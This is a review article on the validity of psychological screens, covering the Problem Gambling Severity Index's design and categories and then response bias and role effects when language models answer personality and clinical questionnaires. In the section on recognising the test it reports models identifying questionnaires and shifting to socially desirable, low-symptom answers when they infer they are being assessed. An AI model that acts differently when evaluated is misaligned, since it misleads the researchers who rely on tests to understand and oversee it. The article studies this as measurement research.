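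Several of these features correct faults in the SOGS. The 12-month period excludes problems that ended long ago, and borrowing or selling things to gamble accounts for only one question instead of half the score. The four answer options record how often something happened, and the four categories replace a single cutoff between probable cases and everyone else. The SOGS came from clinical samples, while Ferris and Wynne validated the PGSI on a sample of the general population, as McCready and Adlaf (2006) point out in *Performance and enhancement of the Canadian Problem Gambling Index (CPGI)*.

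Ferris and Wynne chose the nine questions from a pool of 46, which they expected to cover dependence, consequences and involvement in gambling. According to James and colleagues, the first factor analysis did not show clearly whether there were one, two or three factors, because many questions loaded on more than one. Ferris and Wynne settled on a single factor, repeated the analysis with 20 questions, and kept the nine that loaded most strongly on it. This selection partly explains the PGSI's high internal consistency.

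A total also doesn't show which answers produced it. One person can reach 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight questions, and another by answering "almost always" to two and "most of the time" to a third. There are 8,451 different sets of answers that add up to 8. GambleAware (2022), a British charity, notes that the scoring gives every question the same weight. *Validity of the Problem Gambling Severity Index Interpretive Categories* (Currie, Hodgins and Casey, 2012) argues that a difference of a few points matters much more between 0 and 8 than between 20 and 27.

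### Harm in the definition, addiction in the questions

The Canadian task force behind the project defined problem gambling as "gambling behaviour that creates negative consequences" for the gambler, people close to the gambler, or the community. This public health definition is based on harm and does not require the gambler to have an addiction or any other illness.

Svetieva and Walker (2008) argue in *Inconsistency between concept and measurement* that the PGSI does not measure what this definition describes. Under the definition, a rich retiree who gambles heavily and can afford it is not a problem gambler. Neither is someone who is preoccupied with gambling, needs longer and longer sessions and has withdrawal symptoms, but bets so little that no problems follow. Even chasing losses counts only if it pushes the losses beyond what the person can bear. Yet eight of the nine PGSI questions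 derive from the SOGS or DSM-IV, which were both designed to identify pathological gambling as a disorder of the individual.

The wording of the questions can help test this charge. *Prevalence and Correlates of Problem Gambling in a Representative Sample*, a Norwegian study of 17-year-olds, divides the questions in the usual way, with five on behaviour and four on consequences. The last column below applies a stricter test and shows whether someone whose gambling had done no harm could truthfully report each experience.

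| Question, in short | Usual group | Possible without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Bet more than they could really afford to lose | Behaviour | Yes, if they won |
| Needed larger sums for the same excitement | Behaviour | Yes |
| Went back another day to win back losses | Behaviour | Yes |
| Borrowed money or sold something to gamble | Behaviour | Yes, if they could easily repay or replace it |
| Felt they might have a gambling problem | Behaviour | Yes |
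| Had health problems from gambling, including stress or anxiety | Consequence | No |
| Heard criticism of their betting | Consequence | Yes |
| Had financial problems from gambling, alone or as a household | Consequence | No |
| Felt guilty about their gambling | Consequence | Arguably, if they disapprove of all gambling |

Only two of the nine questions count as harm questions, and they account for 6 of the 27 possible points. Someone who answers "never" to both, "sometimes" to six of the others and "most of the time" to the seventh scores 8 and is classed as a problem gambler. Someone who answers "almost always" to the two harm questions and "never" to the rest scores 6 and is classed as at moderate risk. On the wording alone, Svetieva and Walker are largely right.

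They also find the harm questions too narrow. No PGSI question covers lost jobs, legal trouble or broken relationships, though the one about criticism may hint at broken relationships. Criticism and guilt depend on what people think of gambling. A spouse who considers all betting sinful may object to one lottery ticket a year, while a ruined gambler in a country with little stigma may hear few complaints. Two countries with the same amount of harm could therefore have different average scores.

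Svetieva and Walker's criticism of the original validation is equally sound. PGSI totals correlate at 0.83 with both the SOGS and DSM-IV, but the PGSI took questions from both. A score will correlate with an outcome that shares its content, a fault known as criterion contamination. The DSM-IV committee had itself used the SOGS as a standard. Shaffer and Korn, whom Svetieva and Walker quote, called the result of such borrowing "psychometric tautology". Clinical interviews are a more independent check, but Ferris and Wynne themselves reported that neither the PGSI, the SOGS nor the DSM questions correlated well with them, as Williams and Volberg (2010) note in *Best Practices in the Population Assessment of Problem Gambling*.

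Svetieva and Walker are less convincing when they dismiss a 2004 comparison of three screens by Wenzel and colleagues. The PGSI had the closest relationship of the three to people's own ratings of their gambling problem, their wish for help, their family history, stress and depression. Svetieva and Walker object that this evidence is indirect. But indirect evidence of this kind is what Cronbach and Meehl recommended when no adequate criterion exists, and most of these variables are not in the PGSI. (Self-rating is an exception, since it closely resembles the question about feeling that one might have a problem.)

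Svetieva and Walker wanted separate measures of gambling behaviour and of harm. Researchers still debate the issue. Browne et al. (2025) say the PGSI and similar screens have improved knowledge of gambling harm but are not ideal for a public health approach that judges gambling by its effects on health and wellbeing.

The distinction matters even more for a language model, which has no health or household finances. It can truthfully score points only on the other seven questions, so its total leaves out the part of the PGSI that best fits the index's own definition of problem gambling.

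### One factor or two

Svetieva and Walker's argument would matter less in practice if the same people nearly always had both the behaviour and the harm, because a single total could then stand for either. Researchers have tried to settle this with factor analysis for two decades. James and colleagues list 24 analyses that tested a structure specified in advance, and ten of them either failed to support a simple one-factor model or gave more support to a model with more than one factor.

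Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical method. In 2023, Tseng and colleagues analysed data from 3,740 Australians and concluded that the PGSI measures two factors, dependence and consequences. They used a method designed for continuous measurements, but PGSI answers fall into four ordered categories and most of them are "never". Tabri and Wohl reanalysed the same data with a method meant for such answers and found that a single factor fitted well.

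James and colleagues pooled 13 surveys conducted from 2007 to 2023 in all or part of the United Kingdom. Across these surveys, 42,422 people had completed the PGSI.

1. They fitted a single factor to all nine questions and looked for correlations that it failed to explain. The largest were small and confined to pairs among the first four questions, most often betting more than one can afford and chasing losses.
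2. They fitted two factors, one for the first four questions and one for the other five. The fit improved a little, but the factors correlated at 0.90 by one method of estimation and 0.96 by another, so they ranked people almost identically.
3. They let every question load on both factors, to see if the same groups would emerge without instruction. They did not. With one method, the borrowing question joined the first three questions in six surveys and the last five in four, and it loaded on both factors in the remaining three.
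4. They fitted a bifactor model, in which every question reflects a general factor and some questions also share something extra.

In the notation used earlier for one item, the bifactor model is:

X = a + λG + γS + e

G is the respondent's level on the general factor and S is the level on the specific factor, which the model assumes to be uncorrelated with G. The answer's loading is λ on G and γ (gamma) on S. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the variation in the total comes from G, a quantity called hierarchical omega:

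omega = (sum of the nine λ)² / variance of the total

Suppose, in standardised units, that all nine questions load at 0.8 on G and the first three also load at 0.4 on S. Any two of the first three then correlate at 0.80 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4), while every other pair correlates at 0.64. A researcher would clearly see a cluster in the table of correlations. But G contributes (9 × 0.8)² = 51.84 to the variance of the total, S contributes (3 × 0.4)² = 1.44, and noise adds 2.76. Omega is therefore 51.84 / 56.04, or about 0.93, and S accounts for less than 3% of the total's variance even though it is a real second factor.

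The actual results were similar, with omega for the general factor averaging between 0.91 and 0.925. The specific factor, which mainly involved the first three questions, was too unreliable to score separately. James and colleagues recommend using the single total.

James and colleagues suspect that the extra factor comes largely from how the questions are phrased. The first three are about what respondents do when they gamble, and the other six are about the consequences of gambling. People may answer similarly phrased questions in similar ways. This explanation is plausible, but a question about behaviour almost has to be phrased in terms of behaviour, so the nine questions alone cannot separate the effect of phrasing from a small amount of genuine dependence. James and colleagues propose testing their explanation on people who have completed several gambling questionnaires.

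The evidence for one factor is also weaker for the people a clinician would care about. Only 2,928 of the 42,422 respondents, about 7 per cent, scored above 0, and 293 scored 8 or more. Much of the general factor may reflect the difference between people with some problem and the 93 per cent who answered "never" to every question. When James and colleagues let questions load on two factors, the factors correlated at 0.85 among people who scored at least 1, 0.70 among those who scored at least 3, and 0.50 among those who scored at least 8. Some of this decline is a statistical artefact, because someone who scores few points on one group of questions can reach a total of 8 only by scoring many on the other. James and colleagues also found that the second factor was unreliable at every level. Still, two people with totals of 12 may differ in their mix of behaviour and consequences more than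 a reader would expect from the overall results.

The single factor does not resolve Svetieva and Walker's objection either, because it does not settle whether the sum of the nine answers should be called harm, addiction or severity. They had already pointed out that the developers selected for a single factor.

### Where the middle categories blur

Most users of the PGSI report categories instead of totals. Ferris and Wynne tested only the top category. They argued that sensitivity and specificity did not apply to the other three because people in them were not problem gamblers. But more than 95 per cent of gamblers are in those three categories, and names like "low-risk" and "moderate-risk" imply a difference that should be detectable.

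Currie and colleagues compared the index's four categories on age, sex, income, spending, choice of games and mental health, using Canadian surveys of more than 25,000 people who had gambled in the past year. The lowest and highest categories were distinct. The roughly 85 per cent of gamblers who scored 0 spent little and had the fewest mental disorders. Problem gamblers spent far more than the other groups, and 18.2 per cent of them had a mood disorder, compared with 7.5 per cent of moderate-risk gamblers.

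The low-risk and moderate-risk groups were hard to tell apart. Men made up 58 per cent of one and 59 per cent of the other. Their average psychological well-being, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 78.0 and 77.2, and they played nearly the same number of different games. Moderate-risk gamblers spent twice as large a share of their income on gambling, but both shares were small. The typical low-risk gambler spent a larger share than 73 per cent of all gamblers. The figure was 79 per cent for the typical moderate-risk gambler and 96 per cent for the typical problem gambler.

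Currie and colleagues found substance use disorders in 8.3 per cent of the low-risk group and 14.9 per cent of the moderate-risk group. They did not count this difference as significant because the 99 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. That is a demanding standard, and it may have led them to miss a real difference.

To address this, they redefined low-risk as a score of 1 to 4 and moderate-risk as 5 to 7, and left the other two categories unchanged.

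| Measure | Low-risk, 1–2 | Moderate-risk, 3–7 | Low-risk, 1–4 | Moderate-risk, 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median monthly spending (Canadian dollars) | 30 | 42 | 30 | 100 |
| Median share of income spent | 0.77% | 1.51% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Any mood disorder | 6.6% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Any anxiety disorder | 8.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| Substance use disorder | 8.3% | 14.9% | 10.7% | 9.8% |

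The new groups differ clearly in spending. They also differ in their preference for gambling machines and casino games (27 per cent of the moderate-risk group and 14 per cent of the low-risk group). Mental health did not follow the same pattern, and the possible difference in substance use disappeared. The clearer difference in spending is limited evidence for the new cut-off, because spending rises with the score, so taking people with 3 or 4 points out of the moderate-risk group was almost bound to raise that group's spending. The figures show that 5 is a more useful cut-off than 3, but not that it is a natural boundary.

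Rescoring also made the categories more stable, but not stable enough to rely on for individuals. Currie and colleagues followed 809 adults in Alberta for 14 months, in a sample that over-represented heavy gamblers. Under the original rules, 239 of them (30 per cent) changed category. With the new boundary, 168 did. These rates look tolerable only because 506 people scored 0 both times. Among the 303 who scored above 0 at least once, 79 per cent changed category under the old rules and 55 per cent under the new ones. Only 62 people's totals changed by more than ordinary measurement error could explain.

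Williams and Volberg also arrived at a cut-off of 5, using a different method. Two clinicians judged people's gambling from files containing their answers to four questionnaires, their reported gambling, and details such as income and debt. The clinicians judged only about half of the people with a PGSI total of 3 or more to be problem gamblers, and a cut-off of 5 gave more accurate results. However, the clinicians had read the PGSI answers, so their judgments were not independent of the score they were checking.

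Researchers use both sets of boundaries. *Beyond loot boxes*, a study of gambling-like features in video games, uses the revised categories. *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles*, an Australian study of people affected by someone else's gambling, uses the original ones. A person with a total of 4 is a low-risk gambler in the first study and a moderate-risk gambler in the second, so only the totals can be compared across the two.

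### How the survey changes the rate

The share of people who score above a cut-off depends on how researchers conduct the survey, even when the questions and the cut-off stay the same. Williams and Volberg tested this with 3,028 Canadian adults. They interviewed half in person and half by telephone. They also told half that the survey was about gambling and half that it was about health and recreation.

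Calling a survey a gambling survey multiplied the measured rate of problem gambling by 1.5 to 2.2, depending on the questionnaire. The main reason seems to be that gamblers find such a survey more interesting and are more likely to take part. Interviewing in person multiplied the measured rate by 1.3 to 1.6, mostly because it reached more young people and men, who have more gambling problems. Williams and Volberg think people were also more candid in person.

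The third influence was the gateway question, which determines who can be counted as a problem gambler. Most surveys ask the PGSI questions of anyone who has gambled in the past year. When Williams and Volberg excluded people whose net losses were under $300 a year, the problem gambling rate fell to between 50 and 70 per cent of its original level. Together, the three choices made a fivefold difference. With a PGSI cut-off of 3, the rate was 4.1 per cent in a face-to-face gambling survey with no spending requirement and 0.8 per cent in a telephone survey on health and recreation that had one.

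Such a gateway removes some people whose high scores do not fit their gambling, but it can also remove real cases. A loss of $250 might be serious for someone on a very low income, and the public health definition would count the harm. People also report their losses poorly. In an American national survey cited by Williams and Volberg, gamblers reported being $3 billion ahead at casinos in a year when the casinos took more than $20 billion from them. Williams and Volberg therefore prefer a gateway based on frequency, such as gambling at least once a month. They recommend using it with face-to-face interviews and a neutral description of the survey. This combination gave a problem gambling rate 32 per cent below that of the usual telephone gambling survey.

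British official surveys show a similar pattern. In the data that James and colleagues assembled, the average PGSI score was 0.267 in the British Gambling Prevalence Survey of 2007 and 0.288 in that of 2010. In eight health surveys in England and Scotland between 2012 and 2018, and a ninth in Scotland in 2021, it ranged from 0.166 to 0.228. The surveys also differ in date and other respects, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the word "gambling" on who takes part. But researchers would have to rule out the change of survey as the cause before concluding from the lower scores after 2010 that gambling problems fell.

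The description of a survey distorts a rate mainly by changing who answers, a gateway by changing who is counted, and greater candour by changing the answers. A gateway can also change a language model's rate. If a model refuses to bet in 400 of 1,000 games and exceeds some threshold for reckless betting in 60, the rate is 6 per cent of all games, or 10 per cent if the researcher excludes the games without a bet.

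## Response habits that imitate a psychological profile

All nine PGSI questions are scored in the same direction, so a respondent who tends to pick high answers regardless of the question will get a high total. This tendency is one form of response bias, and another is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Reverse-keyed items can expose both, because a respondent who follows the content will not agree strongly with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

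Early chatbots often agreed with opposite statements. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item personality questionnaire that about a million people had completed online. To measure this habit, they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of those flipped answers from the average for forward-keyed items. With answers on a scale from 1 to 5, a consistent respondent scores about 0 and someone who answers 5 throughout scores 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. Three old models are too few to show how much this habit contributes to differences between models' profiles.

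### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, took up that question with 56 models. They start from an equation for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and θ is the respondent's trait level in the same units. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's bias, b, is the same for every item, and ε is noise.

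On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, a worrier with a trait level of 4 and no bias will answer about 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 will answer about 4 to both. If the questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, these two respondents look the same.

Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves:

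F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The bias shifts both averages in the same direction, while the trait shifts them in opposite directions. The trait estimate is therefore the scale midpoint plus (F − R)/2, and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 minus the midpoint.

In a group that differs mainly in the trait, respondents with a high F have a low R, so the two averages correlate negatively. In a group that differs mainly in bias, F and R rise and fall together. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is Var(b) − Var(θ), and each average has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). The correlation is therefore:

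ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

The correlation ρ is −1 if respondents differ only in the trait, +1 if they differ only in bias, and 0 if the two vary equally. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variance.

### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, whereas Peereboom and colleagues had treated repeated runs of one model as a population. Forty-six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other ten were proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026.

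The models answered a 300-item personality inventory with nearly balanced keying, one item per conversation, at a temperature of zero. The comparison group was 20,993 people who completed the same inventory. The table gives the correlation between F and R for each of the inventory's five traits.

| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
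| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models. Five models gave the same number to every item. Without them the correlations fall slightly, to between +0.55 and +0.74.

These shares describe how respondents differ from one another, not how biased any of them is. Suppose biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 among both people and models, but trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.9 among people and 0.1 among models. Bias then accounts for 10 per cent of the variance among people and 90 per cent among models, although the models are no more biased. A high share can mean that models have large biases, that their trait levels hardly differ, or both.

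Separate estimates for each model suggest that the amount of bias varies by model. Proprietary models had about the same bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Open-weight models were generally more biased. Among them, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the correlation between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

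The cause of the bias is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found that some models agreed too much and others too little, although training a chatbot to please its users might be expected to make it agree too much. A model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire. Similar scores on two sets of similar items are therefore weak evidence of a trait, since a stable bias could also produce them.

### How bias produces reliable scores

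Internal consistency also does not help distinguish response bias from a real profile, unless the questionnaire mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In a hypothetical group of respondents who differ only in bias, every pair of answers to a ten-item questionnaire might correlate at 0.5. If some items are reverse-keyed, the scorer flips those answers, which changes the sign of every correlation between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item.

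| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.06 | −1.11 |

If a real trait produced correlations of the same strength, alpha would be 0.91 in all three rows.

Across five personality scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk, Meyer and colleagues found that the larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between a model's answers to different items (r = −0.95). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero. The relationship was much weaker in people (r = −0.41), whose answers still correlated with each other on balanced instruments.

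Three of the risk measures were choice tasks, and they followed the same pattern. A lottery task is balanced if the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. If the risky option is always B, a model that tends to choose B will look like a risk-taker. A slot machine game has the same weakness if the prompt always lists "bet" before "quit".

A researcher can therefore change a model's profile by choosing different items. In the equation above, a model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 scores 4 for neuroticism if the test uses only forward-keyed items, which suggests a nervous model. If the test uses only reverse-keyed items, the same model scores 2 after flipping, which suggests a calm one.

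When Meyer and colleagues compared such half-profiles, their measure of bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for people. The human figure is based on answers averaged over the whole sample, which partly cancels out individual biases in opposite directions, so a typical person's two half-profiles would differ more. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30).

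Models also differ in ways that a constant response bias cannot explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting or concrete they are. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average and were consistent across qualities. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from another model's. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect what the models do in other tasks.

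### Clinical screens without reverse-keyed items

The GAD-7, a common anxiety screen, asks how often seven problems, such as "trouble relaxing", have bothered the respondent in the past two weeks. Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). According to *Reliability and validity of the Portuguese version of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a higher answer indicates more anxiety on all seven items, and totals of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

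The PGSI also has no reverse-keyed items, as the wording reproduced by The Gambling Clinic (2023) shows. The SOGS has none either, according to the scoring key in the Washington State Health Care Authority's *south oaks gambling screen SOGS*.

The equation then shows how bias alone can affect the totals. The table gives the expected totals for a respondent whose trait level is exactly 1.5, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 3.

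| Bias | Average answer | GAD-7 total | GAD-7 category | PGSI total | PGSI category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Below mild | 4.5 | Moderate-risk |
| 0 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Moderate | 13.5 | Problem gambler |
| +1 | 2.5 | 17.5 | Severe | 22.5 | Problem gambler |

At the same trait level, the GAD-7 result ranges from no significant anxiety to severe anxiety depending on response bias. Because every item is forward-keyed, a bias of +1 produces the same total as a trait level one point higher.

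A respondent who always picks the middle answer looks average on a personality scale but like a likely case on a clinical screen, because most healthy people answer near the bottom of a clinical scale. Only about 5 per cent of the general population score 10 or more on the GAD-7, according to *Using patient-reported outcome measures to assess psychological well-being*. A model that chose at random among the four answers to each question would average 10.5.

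A bias towards one answer can also make a model look healthier than its other answers would suggest. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an experiment by Braun in which models tended to answer "no" to questions in English, and reports that current models still lean strongly towards one of the two answers. A model with a strong enough bias towards "no" would score close to 0 on the SOGS.

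Cut-offs are especially vulnerable because they depend on the absolute level of a score. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of twenty models by having them choose between two acceptable actions. The models' ranking stayed much the same across topics, roles and languages, even when their scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. Such a test can still rank models, but 20 per cent of the GAD-7 scale is 4.2 points, nearly the width of a severity category.

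Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer options for half the items, an easy remedy that nobody has yet tested. On the GAD-7, this could expose a habit of picking the last option, but not a habit of reporting every symptom as frequent. Detecting the second habit requires items that describe the absence of symptoms.

### Does the result carry over to clinical screens?

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk instruments, so applying their findings to the GAD-7 or the PGSI is an inference. Their risk battery did include screens for drug, alcohol, nicotine and gambling problems, but they used the last three in only one condition, in which the model saw a real person's earlier answers before each item.

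Clinical items may also prompt trained denials. A chatbot whose developer has trained it to deny having feelings or a body may answer "not at all" to every item on the GAD-7, for a total score of 0. In the equation, that score could come from a very low trait level or a strong negative bias, but neither describes a trained denial well.

The figure of 81 to 90 per cent comes from a sample of mostly small open-weight models, so the share among leading models could be considerably lower. Half of the models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, while the models that companies offer to the public are usually much larger. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but ten are too few to calculate a reliable correlation for them separately.

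The most important assumption is that bias adds the same amount to every answer. A model might instead misread reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed. Its average on those items, R, would then be θ instead of 2m − θ, so F and R would correlate positively even without bias. An additive bias would distort a GAD-7 total, but misreading reverse-keyed items would not, because the GAD-7 has none.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found signs of two such habits, agreeing with statements regardless of content and misreading reversed statements. They asked models to answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees would, and compared the answers with those of 263 real employees. Fourteen of the models were "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. One of them, Solar Decide Flash, agreed more than people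 did by 3.4 human standard deviations on forward-keyed items and 3.7 on reverse-keyed ones, a nearly constant shift toward agreement. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed less than people did by 0.85 standard deviations on forward-keyed items, but more by 6.2 on reverse-keyed ones. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for the employees, so it seems to have treated many reversed statements as positive ones.

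Meyer and colleagues partly ruled out misreading. Their correlations barely changed when they left out reverse-keyed items containing a negation such as "not", but models could still have misread items that reverse the meaning without one, like the item about resisting new ideas. Better evidence against misreading comes from the five models that gave the same number to every item, and from the lottery tasks, where the options change places and there is no reversed statement to misread. Additive bias therefore probably accounts for a good part of the result, but its exact share is uncertain, as is the size of the error to expect on a clinical screen.

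### A correction to an acquiescence score

Researchers can also mismeasure the bias itself. In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, reported that GPT-5.4 mini was more acquiescent than people by 1.29 human standard deviations. When they recalculated the figure in October, it fell to 0.21.

The first cause was the formula for the original index, which subtracted the average answer on reverse-keyed items from the average on forward-keyed items. This measures acquiescence only if the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers first, as Sühr and colleagues did in 2023. Without flipping, it measures something close to the opposite. Someone who answers 5 to every item scores 0, while someone who follows the items' content perfectly, answering 5 to forward-keyed items and 1 to reverse-keyed ones, scores 4.

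The second cause was that the 13 reverse-keyed items were already flipped in the file of human answers but not in the models' answers. The index therefore measured acquiescence in people and consistency in models, which made a fairly consistent model look like one that agreed with everything. With unflipped answers for both, the original index is 2.00 for people and 1.51 for GPT-5.4 mini, which puts the model below people instead of above them.

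The new index averages the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers without flipping either, which is equivalent to the bias estimate in Meyer and colleagues' equation. The correction also changed the audit's main ranking of how closely models reproduced the human survey data, moving GPT-5.4 mini from first place to tenth.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking a single item whose answer is predictable, such as "I usually resist new ideas." In the file with reverse-scored employee answers, the employees averaged 4.14 on this item and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97, which would suggest that the employees strongly resisted new ideas and the model did not. Before reverse-scoring, the employees' average was 1.86, so almost all of the apparent difference came from the scoring.

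The corrected figure of 0.21 is small, but it is the median for the 47 text-generating models in the October audit, and individual models can be far from it. GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than GPT-5.4 mini, had a shift of 0.53. The small median does not contradict Meyer and colleagues, because one would expect a median near zero if some models lean towards high answers and others towards low ones. The models in the audit were also answering as employees with a given age, job and education, and a change of role can itself move a model's score.

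## Effects of assigned role and questionnaire format on clinical scores

A chatbot's total score on a clinical screening questionnaire can go from 0 to the severe range when a researcher changes its assigned role. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were psychotherapy clients, then gave them more than twenty questionnaires, most of them clinical. They posted the study in December 2025 and added 525 controlled sessions in July 2026.

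### Chatbots as therapy clients

In the first stage, the researchers played the therapist and assured the models that their therapist could be trusted. They asked about early years, failures, relationships and fears, using questions from a list written for human therapists. Gemini compared its initial training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and its later training to strict parenting. Grok described the frustration of hitting "invisible walls". Claude refused to be the client and declined to answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life.

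The other three models then completed the questionnaires in the role of the client, either one item per message or all at once. The table gives some total scores on the GAD-7 anxiety screen, which runs from 0 to 21, and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), which runs from 0 to 30.

| Model and mode | GAD-7, item by item | GAD-7, all at once | EPDS, item by item | EPDS, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
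| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 12 | 11 |

When ChatGPT received the whole questionnaire at once, it reported none of the symptoms it had reported when given one item at a time. The same change raised both Gemini models' anxiety scores and lowered their depression scores, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one format to the other. Each combination also has only one total score, so it is unclear how much a score would change if the researchers repeated the test in the same format.

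The severity labels are uncertain too. Khadangi and colleagues cite the usual GAD-7 thresholds of 5, 10 and 15, but the severity key for their results uses 6, 11 and 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro's total of 15 is therefore severe by the thresholds they cite but moderate by their key.

### Recognising the test

Khadangi and colleagues link the zero scores to the models recognizing the test. When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often named it and then chose answers that indicated few or no symptoms. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being assessed. A questionnaire sent in one message shows the model all the items at once.

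*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song et al., 2025) measured what 21 models knew about four questionnaires on personality, values, morality and dark traits. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at matching each item to the trait it measures. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because anyone can guess that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion. When the models had to reproduce an item from its number, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. But some models knew much more than others. The average model could fill in the most informative word of an item 39 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 could do so 79 per cent of the time.

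Han and colleagues asked models to choose the answer that would produce a given score on an item. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. The experiment did not include clinical screens, but the GAD-7 should be even easier because all its items are plainly about anxiety and a higher answer always adds points. A recent model can therefore produce almost any total that seems to fit the situation. The difference between ChatGPT's scores in the two formats suggests that it sometimes does this without being instructed to.

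### What rewording changes

Many clinical items have no literal answer for a language model. Khadangi and colleagues changed references to time and the body as little as they could, for example replacing "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users". The original phrase specifies a period for a person to recall, but a chatbot in a new conversation with its memory feature switched off has no recent interactions to recall.

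The later experiment used the GAD-7 unchanged. The models had to report how often in the last two weeks they had been so restless that it was hard to sit still. A chatbot has no body, and the conversation had not lasted two weeks. An answer of 0 may therefore be literally true regardless of anxiety, and no higher answer can be literally true.

Rewording an item can make it answerable, but the result is a new item. The baseline and loading in the original item's equation apply only to the wording that people answered. If a researcher replaces trouble sleeping with trouble finishing a response, the answers may depend on length limits. A gambling item about hiding betting slips from a spouse might become one about hiding information from a user, which is a question about honesty. Omitting such items is no better, because it lowers the maximum total and the cut-off no longer marks the same level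 of symptoms.

The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS) is a difficult case because it hardly needs rewording for a chatbot. John Cox, Jeni Holden and Ruth Sagovsky published it in 1987 to detect depression in women who had recently given birth. None of its ten items mentions a birth or a baby, and most are about mood, so a chatbot's result will look like an ordinary depression score. But the choice of items and the cut-off both depend on what is normal for new mothers. For example, the scale omits tiredness and changes in appetite, which are common in new mothers whether or not they are depressed. A language model does not belong to that population, however the items are worded.

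Gemini 3.0 Pro's total was 22. Seven of the ten items concern enjoyment, worry, self-blame and similar feelings, and together they can contribute at most 21 points. Gemini must therefore have scored at least one point on the other three, which are about losing sleep from unhappiness, crying, and thoughts of self-harm. A clinician would follow up any sign of self-harm in a new mother, whatever her total, but a chatbot has no sleep to ask about and no medical history to check.

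Khadangi and colleagues warn that human cut-offs are only a metaphor when applied to models, but they also describe some of the depression scores as compatible with major depressive episodes in perinatal or geriatric samples. Readers could easily mistake this description for a finding about the models.

### The interviewer and the GAD-7

The expanded study tested two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. In one of its four experiments, the researchers asked the same 13 open questions in four interview styles and then gave the GAD-7 one item at a time. Each style had 25 sessions.

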